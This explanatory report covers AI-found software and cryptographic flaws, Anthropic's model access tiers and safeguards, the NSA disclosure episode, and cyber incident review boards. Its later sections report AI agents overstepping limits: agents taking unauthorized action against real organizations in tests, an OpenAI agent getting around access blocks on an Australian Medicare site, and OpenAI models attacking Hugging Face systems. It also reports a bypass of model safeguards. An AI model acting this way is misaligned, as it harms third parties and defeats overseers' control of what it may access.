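| Team takes reports in order of arrival | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| Team checks every report first | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Outside reviewers do all the checking | 0 | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| AI cuts repair time to one day, team checks | 25 | 25 | 25 |
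| AI cuts repair time and outsiders check | 0 | 50 | 0 |

If the team takes reports in order, 240 flaws are waiting after six months, and a new report waits two years. Checking every report first lets the team pick out the worst flaws but leaves no time to repair them. The team can keep up only with both outside reviewers and faster repairs.

A long queue also undermines coordinated disclosure, the practice of telling those who can fix a flaw before telling the public. By convention, the finder publishes the details after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch appears. In the example, most flaws would become public long before their turn in the queue.

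Organizations can patch faster when they repair their own code, because they don't have to persuade a volunteer in another organization to do the work. In three weeks, customers of Claude Security, an Anthropic tool for scanning and repairing code, used the less capable Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. People's time therefore seems to limit repairs to open-source software more than the models' ability does.

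Users still have to install the patch, and AI models shorten the time they have before attackers can exploit the flaw. Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for an already disclosed flaw in the core of Windows, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). The wholesaler in the invented break-in left a patch uninstalled for four months. A company that slow may be in more danger after someone finds and repairs a flaw than before, when perhaps nobody knew about it. Carlini and colleagues recommend automatic updates wherever possible, and want software makers to release security patches without waiting for the next scheduled update. Some weaknesses, such as those in cryptography, can take even longer to remove because many programs share them.

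### Who gains more

The NCSC's David Chismon expects attackers to gain more than defenders at first. Carlini and colleagues think this could happen if AI companies release models carelessly, but they expect defenders to benefit more in the long run.

The argument that attackers will have a short-term advantage is based on how slowly flaws are repaired. An attacker needs only one usable flaw, and can exploit it without writing a report, waiting for a volunteer or worrying about breaking the program. Some old equipment will never get a patch because its maker no longer supports it.

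Defenders have advantages too. A software maker can search a program for flaws before releasing it, when attackers have not seen it, and one fix protects everyone who installs it. Carlini and colleagues compare AI models to fuzzers, programs that feed other software huge numbers of odd inputs to make it fail. When fuzzers were new, people worried that attackers would use them, and attackers did, but today defenders routinely run them on important open-source software.

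The writer Drew Breunig, whom Willison (2026) quotes, sees a contest of spending. In AISI's tests, Mythos Preview got further the more computing it used. Breunig concludes that if this continues, defenders must "spend more tokens discovering exploits than attackers will spend exploiting them". (Tokens are the pieces of text by which AI companies charge for their models.)

But AISI's network contained deliberate weaknesses, and nobody repaired them between attempts. The tests show that spending more helps against a target that doesn't change, but they don't show that real programs have an endless supply of flaws.

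How much defenders gain from going first depends on how many flaws a program has. Suppose it has 100, and a defender and an attacker each find 40 at random. The defender will also have found about 16 of the attacker's flaws and can repair them. If the program has 10,000 flaws, the two will probably have none in common, and the defender's work will hardly hinder the attacker. Mozilla's experience is discouraging because a search with one model left hundreds of flaws for the next to find. It would be a good sign if later searches with equally strong models found far fewer.

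A head start also helps defenders less if it is short. GPT-5.5 came close to Mythos Preview in AISI's tests within about a month of the launch. The best open-weight models had been only months behind closed ones, but AISI warned that this gap did not predict how soon they would match Mythos Preview. In July, British and American government testers found that Kimi K3 still trailed the leading closed American models. Defenders thus had some months before anyone could download a model as capable as Mythos Preview, but by November maintainers had patched only about one in eight of the flaws that Anthropic had reported in open-source software.

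### A company that chooses whom to protect

Anthropic picked the first defenders itself. All 11 launch partners are American organizations, and most are very large companies. A good argument for starting with them is that billions of people use their software and benefit from each repair. A hospital that depends on custom software gains little from these repairs. Two partners, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, also sell security products and received a tool that some of their competitors lacked.

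Anthropic also had a commercial interest, because partners would pay for the model once their free use ran out. At the launch, it suggested that an independent body bringing together companies and governments might eventually be better suited to such work. But the rules in its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), published in October, leave the company in charge of access.

| Level of access | Permitted work | Who can apply | Users |
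|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Responding to attacks, analyzing malware, checking reported flaws | Organizations and individuals | No default limit |
| Red Team | Authorized penetration testing, writing exploits | Organizations | Up to 75 |
| Specialized | Authorized testing of critical systems such as power grids | Organizations | Up to 25 |

Independent researchers and volunteer maintainers can now apply for the lowest level, which addresses part of the criticism. The US government takes part in reviewing applicants for the highest level. At every level, Anthropic forbids extortion and attacks that shut down services, and it usually keeps records of what users do to look for misuse. It can withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees a violation.

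Checking the user's identity does not ensure that the model stays within the user's instructions. During a cyber test at AISI, agents took sustained, unauthorized action against real people and organizations. AISI later examined why Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview, had pursued a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software or services they rely on. Yu and colleagues' penetration testers had a milder version of this problem when their AI went beyond the systems they had permission to test.

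Another approach is to give defenders the model's results without direct access to it. From August, Claude Security could scan a customer's code with Mythos 5 and list its flaws with suggested patches, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). The customer cannot ask the scanner for an exploit. A precise description of a flaw could still help an attacker, so it matters that customers scan only code they own. Anthropic also set aside $35 million in model use for organizations that help repair open-source software.

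### One model in two forms

Anthropic always intended to release models of this kind widely once it could block dangerous requests. When it announced the June expansion, it wrote that it did not have strong enough safeguards and knew of no other developer that did. On June 9 it released Claude Fable 5 to the public with new safeguards that it considered sufficient.

Someone then found a way around the safeguards, which led the US government to impose export controls. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 returned on July 1 with a new filter that stopped this technique "in over 99% of cases", according to Poireault (2026), *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. An attacker can try more than once, and may find a different technique.

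On November 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anyone can use Fable, but it has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Security organizations can apply for Mythos, which has fewer restrictions. When Fable's cybersecurity safeguards flag a request, the weaker Opus 4.8 usually answers it instead, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

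The abilities that the safeguards restrict keep growing. Mythos 5.2 scored 89.6 percent on CVE Rediscovery, one of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, compared with 78.3 percent for Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5.2 also costs about a third as much per token as Mythos Preview did. This makes searching for flaws cheaper for defenders, and for any attacker who gets past the safeguards or obtains access under false pretenses.

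In April, an attacker would have had to get into one of about 50 organizations, or into Anthropic, to use the strongest model. With Fable, the public can reach the same underlying model, and the safeguards have to distinguish defenders from attackers by their requests. Pogorelec reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) that Fable 5.2 blocked 55 percent fewer requests than its predecessor in early tests, though Anthropic says its safeguards are just as strong. Both can be true if the new safeguards block fewer harmless requests. Suppose the old safeguards blocked 1,000 requests, 900 of them harmless. The new ones could block 450 requests, including all 100 harmful ones, but they could also block 450 and let 20 harmful ones through. The percentage alone therefore cannot show whether the safeguards became more accurate or more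 lenient.

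## Cryptographic weaknesses found by AI: who is told, and when

Someone who finds a flaw in other people's software has to decide whom to tell. Publishing it immediately warns users, but also alerts attackers before a patch exists. Telling only the maker avoids this, but a maker under no pressure may leave the flaw in place for years. Coordinated disclosure is a compromise in which the finder warns the maker privately, then publishes the details after a deadline, usually 90 days, even if the patch is late. Publication also lets outsiders check that the flaw was real and that the patch works.

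Telling the maker first suits a flaw that one maker can repair within months. In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had to decide what to do about weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data secret and proves who sent it. They told the US government, which protects American networks but also exploits flaws to spy on others.

### How the US government decides

An intelligence agency that learns of a flaw can report it so it can be fixed, or keep it secret and use it. *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017) sets out how to choose, favoring disclosure unless there is "a demonstrable overriding interest" in using the flaw. Officials from many agencies discuss each case on an Equities Review Board, which can decide to notify the product's maker or temporarily restrict the information.

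When it published the policy, the White House explained that the board includes agencies that protect networks, as well as the State and Commerce departments. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and secures the government's most sensitive systems, runs the secretariat. According to JD Supra's *White House Announces Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process*, the secretariat keeps the records and publishes an unclassified report every year.

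Suppose the NSA had found the flaw in the veterinary wholesaler's web program, and a foreign ministry ran the same program. Keeping the flaw secret would let the agency spy on the ministry, but the wholesaler and every other user would stay exposed to anyone else who found it.

In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the privacy and security specialist Soghoian (2026) argues that the process favors secrecy and probably doesn't cover attacks on the mathematics of cryptography. An earlier version of the policy mentioned flaws in NSA-approved cryptographic functions, which could mean flaws in the mathematics or only in a program that implements it. The process governs what the government does with a flaw, and does not stop a company from publishing one that its own researchers found.

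The NSA's history makes some outsiders reluctant to trust it with such decisions. Kostyuk and Landau (2022) describe how Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, disclosed in 2013 that the agency had subverted a cryptographic standard issued by NIST, making supposedly secure communications easy to decrypt. Some governments and companies then wanted their own standards, but no credible alternative to NIST emerged.

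### Why a method is harder to repair than a program

In 2014, researchers found a bug called Heartbleed in OpenSSL, software that many websites used to encrypt connections. The bug let attackers read passwords and keys from a server's memory. Bloomberg reported, citing two anonymous sources, that the NSA had known about the bug for at least two years and used it. The agency denied this. The flaw was in OpenSSL's code and not in the mathematics of the encryption, so programmers could correct the code and websites could install the new version.

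When the method itself is weak, every program that uses it correctly is weak too, and no single maker can patch them all. People must replace the method in browsers, servers, phones and industrial equipment, and both ends of a connection must support the replacement. The wholesaler could upgrade its website in a day but might still have to keep the old method enabled for clinics with older computers. The NSA warns that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later (DiMolfetta, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*, 2026).

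Replacing the method also does nothing for data that someone has already copied. According to the NSA, adversaries are collecting encrypted information now in order to decrypt it later. Suppose some data must stay secret for x years, replacing the method takes y years, and attackers will be able to break the old method z years from now. The last data sent with the old method has to stay secret until x + y years from now, so some of it is exposed if

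x + y > z

Suppose medical records must stay secret for 20 years, replacing their encryption takes three years, and an attack is ten years away. The secrecy and replacement periods add up to 23 years, well over the ten years before the attack. Even if the encryption were replaced overnight, records copied today would become readable in ten years, halfway through the time they should stay secret.

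Defenders already have a replacement, which they lack for most bugs. NIST has published standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. A large enough quantum computer, if somebody builds one, could break some of today's encryption. Organizations can start switching to the new standards without knowing what Anthropic and OpenAI found.

### What happened in late 2026

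The AI companies made some of their work on cryptography public. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described improved attacks on HAWK, a new digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected a system in use, so publishing them put nobody at immediate risk. On November 30, the company published research on lattices, the mathematics behind the post-quantum standards. Soghoian reports that outside cryptographers found it interesting but not a threat to anything in use.

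Other findings stayed private. On December 2, the NSA, the White House's cyber office (ONCD) and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The agencies said they saw no "immediate and widespread threat" (*Joint Statement from ONCD, NSA, and CISA on Recent Advances*). The same day, the NSA told operators of the government's most sensitive systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum methods, Matishak and Martin report in *Feds* (2026).

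Eight technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, supported the call. Edoardo Persichetti of Florida Atlantic University told Newsweek that such a warning from the NSA was "quite rare" (Paoletto, 2026, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*). British officials also confirmed that there was an undisclosed discovery, and the head of Cloudflare said his company had been briefed (both quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*).

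The New York Times reported on December 3 that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit any further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency. The newspaper cited people familiar with the matter, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). The NSA had reportedly made the request weeks earlier. As of December 4, neither the agency nor the companies had publicly confirmed or denied it.

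In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies said the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, have always existed, do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and pose no immediate threat to the public. They also said they had promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when.

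The companies have restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries, and are adding safeguards to keep their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They did not announce a pause or mention a request for one. They defended testing models' cryptographic abilities before release, saying that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act.

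A day later, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the administration had asked the companies to pause and that it was unclear whether all had complied. On December 8, the NSA disputed such reports, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

| Question | On the record | Press reports |
|---|---|---|
| Which companies reported progress to the government? | Anthropic and OpenAI | Google too, to a lesser extent |
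| When did talks begin? | No date given | In the summer |
| Did the government ask for a pause? | The companies' statement does not mention one, and the NSA disputes the reports | Yes |
| Did the companies pause? | They announced restrictions but no pause | Unclear |
| Which methods are weak? | Not disclosed | Only guesses by outsiders |

The public also does not know whether the two companies found the same weaknesses, how much computing power an attack would need, or who outside the companies and the government has seen the details.

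A company that needs the NSA's goodwill for its next model could find it hard to refuse a request from the agency, even if no law required it to agree. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes slows them, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several.

### What secrecy gains and what it costs

Keeping a cryptographic weakness secret gives people time to replace the affected methods. Publishing a practical attack could also lower the skill barrier if programmers built it into a tool such as a malware kit. Even naming the weak method would help a rival by narrowing the search for the flaw.

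According to VandeHei, intelligence officials also fear that China could steal the companies' work and use it to make its own progress. Restricting access to the findings reduces this risk. A pause would reduce it further, because there would be fewer findings to steal, but it would not affect what China's researchers discover themselves.

How long secrecy lasts depends on how soon somebody else finds the same weakness. Suppose five other groups are looking, and each has a 10 percent chance of finding it in any year. The chance that at least one succeeds within three years is

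1 − 0.9^15 ≈ 0.79, or 79 percent

If each group's yearly chance were only 1 percent, the figure would be 14 percent. These numbers are invented, but the real chance probably rises as models improve. If Anthropic and OpenAI found the same weakness within a few months of each other, that would suggest others could find it soon. If they found different ones, there may be more weaknesses than anyone has reported.

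Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish replacing the old cryptography in their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had planned. Companies with fewer specialists will probably take longer. The usual 90 days before disclosure would be far too short for them, and may already have passed if Anthropic and OpenAI first reported a weakness in the summer. But without any deadline, outsiders cannot tell when the secrecy should end. Anthropic and OpenAI have not announced a date for publishing their methods.

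Keeping the details secret also makes it harder to decide what to replace first. In its December 3 statement, NIST tells organizations to start with critical and high-risk systems but names no weak methods. NIST also expresses confidence in the post-quantum standards after an assessment of Anthropic's research, which Soghoian takes to be the published work on lattices. He fears a rushed migration that would cost more than a planned one and could take important systems offline. If the wholesaler's only programmer spends the winter replacing cryptography, someone else has to install the patches that protect against ordinary extortion attacks.

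The official messages "no immediate threat" and "immediately accelerate" are consistent if an attack is years away and replacing the encryption also takes years, but they sounded contradictory and added to the confusion. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised businesses to move quickly. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the conflicting warnings had rattled markets by the end of the week, and that the government and the companies coordinated their statements to calm the markets.

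### Claims that outsiders cannot check

Outsiders have to rely on claims from companies that benefit when their models look powerful, and from an agency with an interest in secrets. The British confirmation helps a little, but British officials may have relied on what the Americans told them. As Soghoian understands it, the cryptographers who know the details have promised to keep them secret and would risk losing access to further information if they spoke.

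Some claims are easy to check once the finder shares the method. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a cryptography blog post about the July findings, points out that anyone can run the attack on a weaker version of HAWK and see it recover the secret keys. The AES result was harder to confirm because it only makes an attack faster. Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof, can help, but a human expert still has to check that the proof is about the right statement.

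A company with a complete attack could convince outsiders without publishing how it works, for example by forging a signature that they chose, but this would reveal which cryptographic method was weak. A partial attack might take too much computation to carry out, so the company would have nothing to demonstrate. A committee of independent cryptographers could review the work in confidence and publish only its verdict, but people would have to trust the committee. If the NSA chose its members, people might not trust it, partly because of the Snowden disclosures.

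Soghoian also asks whether the NSA already knew of the weaknesses and kept them secret to use them. Only people with access to classified information could answer. If the NSA did know, an earlier warning could have given everyone more time to replace the old methods.

### Careful disclosure without slower research

The Turing Award-winning cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supports delaying publication when a discovery threatens systems in use and people need time to protect them (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). She also welcomes closer coordination between AI companies, security agencies and cryptographers, but she opposes slowing the research itself, as a pause would.

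Goldwasser's main reason is that people trust a cryptographic method because many experts have tried to break it and failed. With less research, a weak method would look just as strong as a sound one. She also argues that no single country or small group of AI companies can keep mathematical discoveries to itself, so a pause would not stop adversaries from making them. She co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products and is named in the article. The company could gain from more spending on cryptography, but that does not make her argument wrong.

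The July results support Goldwasser. HAWK was designed for use after the move to post-quantum methods, and Anthropic's researchers found a weakness in it before anyone depended on it. A pause on all cryptography research would stop this kind of check while organizations are hurrying to adopt new methods, and a mistake in one of those methods would mean replacing everything again. As a precaution, Goldwasser recommends combining methods based on different mathematics and building systems in which they are easy to exchange, according to EconoTimes' *Goldwasser Urges Faster Post-Quantum Preparation as AI Advances* (2026).

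Her argument is weaker for research that stays secret. The scrutiny she describes comes from many people publishing and criticizing one another's work, and a finding that only two companies and a few officials can read gets little of it. A short pause in research on attacks against methods that everyone is already abandoning might also do defenders little harm, since they know which methods to use instead. The request that The New York Times described would have let a small team continue, but it is unclear from public accounts whether that team could also have tested the replacements.

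## Boards that investigate cyber incidents

After a cyberattack, other organizations can avoid the same mistakes if they learn what went wrong. The victim may not want to tell them, because a full account could embarrass the company and help anyone who sues it. The United States in 2022 and Australia in 2026 therefore set up boards to investigate serious incidents and publish the lessons.

The idea comes from aviation. After a plane crash in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) looks for the cause and recommends changes, but it doesn't punish anyone or write regulations. Airlines that weren't involved in the crash can then correct the same fault in their own planes.

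### The US board and its three reports

President Joe Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2021. Its members were government officials and private-sector experts who worked on reviews part-time. The FBI and the NSA had seats. Companies could refuse to cooperate, and the board could only recommend changes.

Jeff Greene led the White House team that drafted the order and later served on the board. In *What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?* (2025), he calls the comparison with the NTSB loose. Investigators reach a crash after it is over, but intruders may still be inside a network when a cyber investigation begins. Between accidents, the NTSB also has staff who look for trends and check whether anyone has followed its recommendations. Greene wants the cyber board's staff to do similar work, because few organizations can keep a skilled team idle until the next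 big attack.

The board's first report examined a flaw in Log4j, a free component used in a very large number of programs. It recommended better reporting, closer monitoring of threats and changes in how organizations approach security. The second was about Lapsus$, a group of mostly young attackers who broke into major companies with simple tactics. It recommended login methods that phishing cannot defeat and better security at phone companies. The third, dated March 2024, examined how Chinese hackers broke into Microsoft's email service, Exchange Online, in 2023 and stole tens of thousands of emails from senior US officials' accounts.

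Greene thinks Lapsus$ was a poor choice because security companies had already published a lot about the group, and the board had no special access that would let it add more. He wants future boards to investigate particular incidents rather than groups or general problems, and only incidents that caused or could have caused serious, widespread harm. He also wants boards to wait until an incident is over, and to investigate it only if they expect practical results and wouldn't be repeating other people's work.

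### How one investigation can protect others

The Microsoft case met most of these conditions. If the veterinary wholesaler had used Exchange Online, the intruders could have read its email even if it had patched every computer it owned, because Microsoft's errors gave them access to essentially any account. Customers could neither correct the errors nor find out about them on their own.

The board could interview the people involved at Microsoft and in the government. It concluded that the intrusion was preventable, blamed "a cascade of Microsoft's avoidable errors" and criticized the company's attitude to security. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, then told all employees to choose security whenever it conflicted with another priority. The company also said it was working on all 16 of the board's recommendations, according to *Fighting AI Cyberattacks Starts With Knowing They're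 Happening* (Egan and Nie, 2026).

One company could therefore remove a danger to all its customers. The Log4j and Lapsus$ reports were less able to reduce risk, because thousands of organizations had to update their programs or change how employees log in. Greene expects the Log4j flaw to persist for a generation or more.

The evidence that the Microsoft review prevented later attacks is indirect. Nadella's message and the company's promises show that Microsoft responded, but nobody can measure how many break-ins, if any, the review prevented. Microsoft also had other reasons to improve, since the stolen emails belonged to the US government, an important customer. Greene, who advised the board's chair during the review, is not a neutral judge of its success.

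### The unfinished telecommunications inquiry

In late 2024 the board began to investigate Salt Typhoon, a Chinese group that had broken into American telecommunications companies. This time the attack was still going on. The companies needed help from CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, but feared that anything they told CISA would reach the board.

The board's structure encouraged this fear, because its recommendations went to the secretary of homeland security through CISA's director. Greene, then a senior CISA official, spent much of his time assuring companies that the agency would not pass on what they said. He found that companies were more comfortable giving sensitive information to criminal investigators and intelligence agencies than to an agency whose only job was to defend them. He says that perhaps the biggest mistake in the board's design was the failure to make it visibly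 independent.

Egan and Nie mention other weaknesses, including the board's limited resources, part-time members and lack of subpoena power, the legal power to demand evidence. Members from technology companies often had to withdraw from reviews because of conflicts of interest, and the board could not easily add voting members to replace them. The executive order also gave the board little guidance on which incidents to review.

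The Trump administration dismissed all the board's members just after taking office in January 2025, before they had finished the Salt Typhoon review. The dismissals were part of a wider move that the administration said was aimed at "eliminating the misuse of resources". Egan and Nie describe the board as dissolved, but Greene points out that the administration left the executive order in force. It could have appointed new members, but had not by September 2025.

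Nearly two years after the hack became public, senators Mark Warner and Ted Cruz introduced a bill to create a group of officials and companies that would write voluntary security practices for the telecom industry (Starks, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate leaders introduce bill to bolster telecom cybersecurity*). The group would have to write these practices without the findings of a completed review.

### Australia's no-fault board

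Australia modeled its Cyber Incident Review Board partly on the American one but gave it a firmer legal basis. Parliament provided for it in the Cyber Security Act 2024, so a new government could not abolish it by withdrawing an order. The Australian government named the board's members in May 2026.

The Australian Department of Home Affairs explains in *The Cyber Incident Review Board* that the cyber security minister, the National Cyber Security Coordinator, a board member or an affected organization can refer an incident to the board in writing. The panel that conducts the review consists of the chair, at least one of the six other standing members, and at least one outside expert from a pool of people eligible for a security clearance. Reviews begin only after the response to the incident has ended, which avoids the conflict that arose in the Salt Typhoon inquiry.

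Under the act, the chair can ask organizations for information and, if a request fails, require them to hand over documents. The American board could not compel organizations to do this. Greene wants a new US board to have a limited power to do so, perhaps with approval from officials outside the board, and expects that companies would usually cooperate if they knew the board had that power.

The Australian board conducts no-fault reviews, which look for lessons without assigning blame or deciding who is responsible. Suppose an administrator at the veterinary wholesaler put off the patch because her manager had forbidden any interruption to the ordering website. If the investigators might blame her, she could find it safer to say she forgot. They would then recommend better reminders, when the company needed a rule about who may delay a patch. If the manager gave the instruction in conversation,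 documents might not reveal it either.

One objection to the rule against assigning blame is that blame can be useful. The US board criticized Microsoft unusually directly, and Egan and Nie credit it with holding the company accountable. A board that cannot say who was responsible may put less pressure on a careless supplier. Customers deciding whether to stay with a supplier may also want to know whether it was careless or unlucky.

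The no-fault rule does not stop courts or regulators from holding a company liable, and the board can still describe what failed. The board could hardly explain how intruders got into an email service without revealing a flaw in the service. But the difference between "the company did not replace an old key" and "the company should have replaced it" matters to a company's reputation. The rule makes most sense when investigators need people to talk and someone else can impose penalties.

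Australia's board is also not completely separate from government or industry. Department of Home Affairs staff support it, and most of its members work for large companies, according to the government's press release, *Cyber Incident Review Board established* (2026). The chair, Narelle Devine, is global head of information security at the phone company Telstra. The chair is supposed to sit on every review panel, so a breach at Telstra would create a conflict of interest.

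### The OpenAI agent in Australia's Medicare statistics

Soon after the board's creation, Australia had a new kind of incident. On June 18, 2026, an experimental OpenAI agent researching government spending on medicines for skin conditions got around access blocks on a website for statistics about Medicare, the public health insurance system. It opened files that were not public and wrote files to an internal server.

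OpenAI said it had not authorized these actions and had found no evidence that the agent opened medical records. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) reports that the company notified the government through a public mailbox on September 10, which was 84 days after the incident. Services Australia, the agency that runs the website, took five more days to report it to the national cyber security center. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) also describes delays within the government, citing officials' emails and texts.

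The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C), rather than the new board, reviewed the government's handling of the incident and published its findings on November 10, two months after OpenAI's message. *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident* called the timing and method of OpenAI's first disclosure inadequate. It also found that officials were slow to consider what the incident meant for policy, because their well-tested procedures for malicious attacks did not help them recognize a novel incident caused by an AI company's own agent.

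The government accepted all 18 recommendations. Several of them ask officials to consider a measure, so accepting them does not create the measure.

| Subject | What the government agreed to |
|---|---|
| Reporting | Consider a duty for AI companies to report misbehaving models and incidents caused by agents within a set time |
| Criminal law | Examine penalties for serious violations, and a possible offense of failing to prevent harm by a model |
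| Government systems | Strengthen basic defenses, train staff in AI and connect fewer systems to the internet |
| AI companies | Explore staff exchanges and encourage companies to do safety work in Australia |
| Crisis plans | Consider how AI affects each kind of emergency and report by the end of 2026 |

The government also announced that it would set up an AI safety regulator, according to AAP's *AI safety watchdog to be set up after Medicare breach* (2026).

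A reporting deadline would address the most obvious failure, but its effect depends largely on when the reporting period begins. If a company has three days from discovering an incident, it can delay its report by not looking for incidents. A duty to report works best with a duty to keep and check records of what AI agents do.

### Egan and Nie's AI Security Review Board

Egan and Nie, of the think tank Center for a New American Security, proposed an AI Security Review Board in February 2026. They start from the Chinese espionage campaign that used Claude. Anthropic found the campaign because the attackers used its service, but the US government has no systematic way to tell whether an attack depended on new AI abilities or on conventional methods.

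Australia's first online census failed within hours in 2016, and many people suspected a foreign government. Months of investigation traced the failure to an amateur attack on a badly prepared system. If the same thing had happened ten years later, people might well have suspected AI agents, with as little evidence.

The proposed board would have full-time members from government, industry and civil society, including specialists in how models and agents behave. It would have its own funding, subpoena power and a duty to publish its findings.

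| | US Cyber Safety Review Board | Australian board | Egan and Nie's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Order in force, members dismissed | Members appointed in May 2026 | Not created |
| Members | Part-time, from government and the private sector | Seven standing members and a pool of experts | Full-time, from government, industry and civil society |
| Compulsory evidence | No | Documents | Subpoena power |
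| Blame | Could criticize a company | Cannot assign blame | Meant to hold companies accountable |

Subpoena power would help a board answer questions about attackers' skill that the attacks of 2025 and 2026 left open. When an internet provider lost subscriber records, for example, Microsoft could not tell how the human operator and the AI had divided the work. A board could demand the victim's logs, then order an AI company to produce the attacker's conversations with its model. Together, these records might show whether the attacker understood each step or only named the target.

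This works only if the records exist and the board can obtain them. An American subpoena has little force over an attacker in another country or a Chinese model developer, and a developer has no record of what people do with a model after they download it.

Egan and Nie see their board as an addition to two existing laws. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 provides for reports to the government within 72 hours, so that officials can spot patterns and send help, but not for deep investigations. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from some legal consequences when they share information about threats. Congress has kept extending it for short periods, and in November 2026 it was due to expire on December 11. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*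 that banks, utilities and other industries wanted an extension to 2035.

### Bills in Congress

Senator Warner introduced a broader bill, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, on July 21. It would have NIST, the standards institute, collect voluntary reports of AI incidents and publish them in a database. NIST would look for the causes of each incident, give priority to critical infrastructure and widely used systems, and remove victims' names unless they agreed to be named. It would have to consult the AI system's developer before publishing anything about a safety incident.

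The database would distinguish security incidents, in which someone steals information about an AI system or manipulates it, from safety incidents, in which an AI system's operation puts life, health, property or the environment at greater risk. These categories do not fit every attack in which criminals use AI. If someone used an open-weight model to attack the veterinary wholesaler, nobody would have stolen or manipulated the model, so the attack would probably count only as a safety incident, and only if it endangered property. NIST would have to publish examples of a "material" increase in risk.

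Voluntary reporting protects companies that come forward, but as with Miessler's ledger of attacks, an increase in reports would not necessarily mean more incidents.

Warner's bill would also create an AI Risk Board, with members from inside and outside government. The board would decide how to recognize dangerous AI abilities and recommend good practice, but its job would not include investigating incidents. A separate provision would give the NSA access to the strongest models before release. Another would require agencies to report on the government's process for deciding whether to disclose software flaws, including whether AI is finding too many flaws for the process to handle and whether attackers now find the same flaws so quickly that keeping one secret makes less sense.

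The bill had no co-sponsors as of August, according to the American Institute of Physics tracking page *Secure AI Development Act of 2026* (2026).

Two other proposals would make reporting compulsory. Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June, would require developers to report safety incidents. In July, Moran and Representative Ted Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act after OpenAI models attacked the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during an internal test, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026). The bill would require a way to shut models down, incident reports, and preserved records for investigators, according to Lieu's office in *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). Without the last requirement, a company might delete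 records before even a board with subpoena power could obtain them.

In November, lawmakers from both parties proposed a board to review cyber and AI incidents, along with safeguards for the government's AI agents and closer coordination between CISA and technology companies (DiMolfetta, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*, 2026). The proposal followed a series of failures that grounded flights, stopped cash machines and cut people off from their email. AFP's *Old infrastructure, AI-driven fixes behind wave of US outages* (2026) attributes them to aging systems and repairs made with AI, not to attackers. A board that investigated such accidents would resemble the NTSB more than the old cyber board did. To avoid the old board's problems, it would need the power to demand evidence and members whom a president could not easily dismiss.

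Bills that do not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 lapse and must be reintroduced. In September, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The next Congress may be more receptive. Democrats won both houses in November, and incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

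### Whether a board can anticipate the next attack

A board that investigates past incidents can prevent future ones if attackers keep using the same method and potential victims act on the findings. The number of break-ins prevented is roughly

r × (L − T) × q × a

where r is the number of break-ins a month, L is how many months attackers use the method, T is how many months pass before organizations act on the report, q is the chance that the board finds the real cause, and a is the share of potential victims that follow its advice.

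Suppose a method causes ten break-ins a month for two years, 240 in all. A board needs a year to investigate, has a 50 percent chance of finding the cause, and persuades 40 percent of potential victims to act on its findings. The table shows how much different improvements would help.

| Invented board | Break-ins prevented |
|---|---|
| As described | 24 |
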